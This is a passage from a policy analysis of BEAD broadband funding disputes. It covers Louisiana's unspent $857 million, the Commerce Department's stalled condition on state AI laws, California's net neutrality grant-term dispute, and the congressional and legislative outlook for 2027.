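In its last known plan, from 2025, Louisiana's broadband office, ConnectLA, hoped to spend its leftover money on education, workforce training and economic development. The new round does nothing for these purposes. The day after the September announcement, NTIA said that guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

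Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and five other senators pressed NTIA about BEAD's non-deployment funds in a letter to Lutnick and Roth. The letter became public on September 29, about a week after Roth's summer deadline had passed. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) lists the other signers as Jeanne Shaheen, Susan Collins, Angus King, Catherine Cortez Masto and Mark Warner. The senators called the new construction round "a worthy goal" but said NTIA could release guidance on other uses at the same time. Their examples included workforce development, telehealth connections and technical help for rural small businesses, according to *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (Roll Call, 2026). ConnectLA had wanted to fund similar work.

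On November 13, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa urged NTIA to spend the savings on connecting unserved locations instead of non-deployment activities (Hearn, 2026, *GOP Sen. Ernst Takes a Final Shot at Wasteful BEAD Spending*). Her point is reasonable, since Congress created BEAD mainly to build networks. But the 2021 law also permits other uses, and under NTIA's cap most of Louisiana's remainder probably cannot go to construction. If NTIA took Ernst's advice and kept the cap, the state could lose access to most of the $857 million even if no one objected to its AI laws.

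Louisiana has been receiving its construction money and was paying providers by the summer, according to *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, by the consultancy Stateside. (The $1.3 billion that Stateside gives for the buildout is actually the state's whole allocation.) Roth told the House in June that fixed wireless projects had connected communities in Louisiana and Nebraska. Progress was slow, though. In late June, Community Networks put the number of homes with new infrastructure at a few hundred nationwide.

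Louisiana had apparently received none of the remaining $857 million by mid-November. It could not have spent the money on ConnectLA's plans without NTIA's guidance, and the new construction round had just begun.

### Whether anyone enforced the December order

The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and the policy notice were both due on March 11. As of early December, apparently no news outlet had reported the list's publication. Roth said on June 30 that she had not made a final decision about the notice. On September 3, Broadband Breakfast described the AI rules as still to come, and Roll Call's September 29 article on the senators' letter again described the guidance as overdue.

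Without the notice, NTIA had no AI condition to apply to any state. Every state was still waiting for its leftover money, including Illinois and New York, which had regulated AI, and Louisiana, where sponsors had given up bills. Roth never renounced the condition, though, and if NTIA issues it in 2027, Commerce will be able to examine all seven AI measures that Louisiana passed in 2026 as existing laws. The data privacy law, Act 502, is probably the most exposed because of its rules on profiling.

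Illinois is a limited test of how the administration treats a state that ignores its wishes on AI. NTIA approved the state's construction plan the month after the governor signed its law on advanced models. Illinois had not yet signed its award agreement in late September, but it had evidently accepted its money by November 3, when *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) described California as the last state to do so. Illinois therefore kept its construction grant despite the AI law. This is weak evidence of what NTIA will do with the rest of the money, because the December order never threatened construction money.

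The delay also made the condition hard to challenge in court. A state that sued in 2026 would have had no policy notice or refusal of money to contest, and government lawyers could have argued that NTIA might never withhold anything. Meanwhile, legislators still had to take the threat into account.

### California's dispute over grant terms

California did face a written condition, but it was unrelated to AI. The BEAD grant terms that the administration revised in November 2025 require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all websites and apps alike. States must also stop enforcing rules that influence the price of broadband, according to Johnson. California had until November 1, 2026, to accept, and the restrictions would last 14 years, as Dayen wrote in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026).

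Advocacy groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse. One of them, Public Knowledge, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than 11 times the value of the grant. But the grant would bring internet access to 270,000 people.

On November 3 California announced that it was accepting the $1.4 billion but still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). The California Public Utilities Commission sent the Commerce Department a letter calling the terms vague and denying that they overrode state law. The administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). California has reserved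 the right to bring legal challenges, while NTIA maintains that the award terms still control (The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026).

Writing a restriction into the grant agreement that a state signs is a second way to use BEAD money against state law. It is in some respects stronger than the December order because officials do not need a list of onerous laws. NTIA could try the same with AI when it releases the leftover money. Louisiana could then accept the money and dispute the term, as California did, but NTIA might accuse it of breaking the agreement.

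A court ruling for California would help Louisiana more than a ruling against California would hurt it. Conditions on net neutrality and internet prices are at least about broadband, so the federal government can connect them to the grant's purpose fairly easily. If a court rejected even those, a condition about AI in insurance would be hard to defend. If California lost, Louisiana could still argue that its AI laws have much less to do with the grant.

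### Congress and Louisiana's 2027 session

Congress could settle the matter by repealing the December order or by preempting state AI laws itself. By mid-June it had stalled on federal AI rules, the Associated Press reported. A pending bill that Matsui co-sponsors would repeal the order. Repeal would leave state laws in place and free NTIA from the instruction to write an AI condition, though the agency could still attempt one under its general powers. Trump would presumably veto the bill, so its supporters would need two thirds of each chamber. In its March framework, the administration instead asked for a federal law that would displace many state rules. Such a law could invalidate a Louisiana statute whether or not the state wanted broadband money.

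Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will then control the committees that question Lutnick and Roth. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told AI companies to prepare for more congressional oversight and for inquiries early in the new Congress. Its advice was not about broadband, but House Democrats called the funding condition unlawful in March and will have more power to demand the missing documents.

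Louisiana Representative Mandie Landry told the Louisiana Radio Network that she expects some colleagues to seek stronger rules on AI in political advertising in 2027. Such bills restrict campaigns and require little of the AI industry, so they are unlikely to provoke the federal government. Reviving the insurance or employment bills would be a harder decision for a legislator, because the session runs from April 12 to June 10, when, on the current schedule, Louisiana will be taking bids for the new construction round or waiting for NTIA to approve the results.
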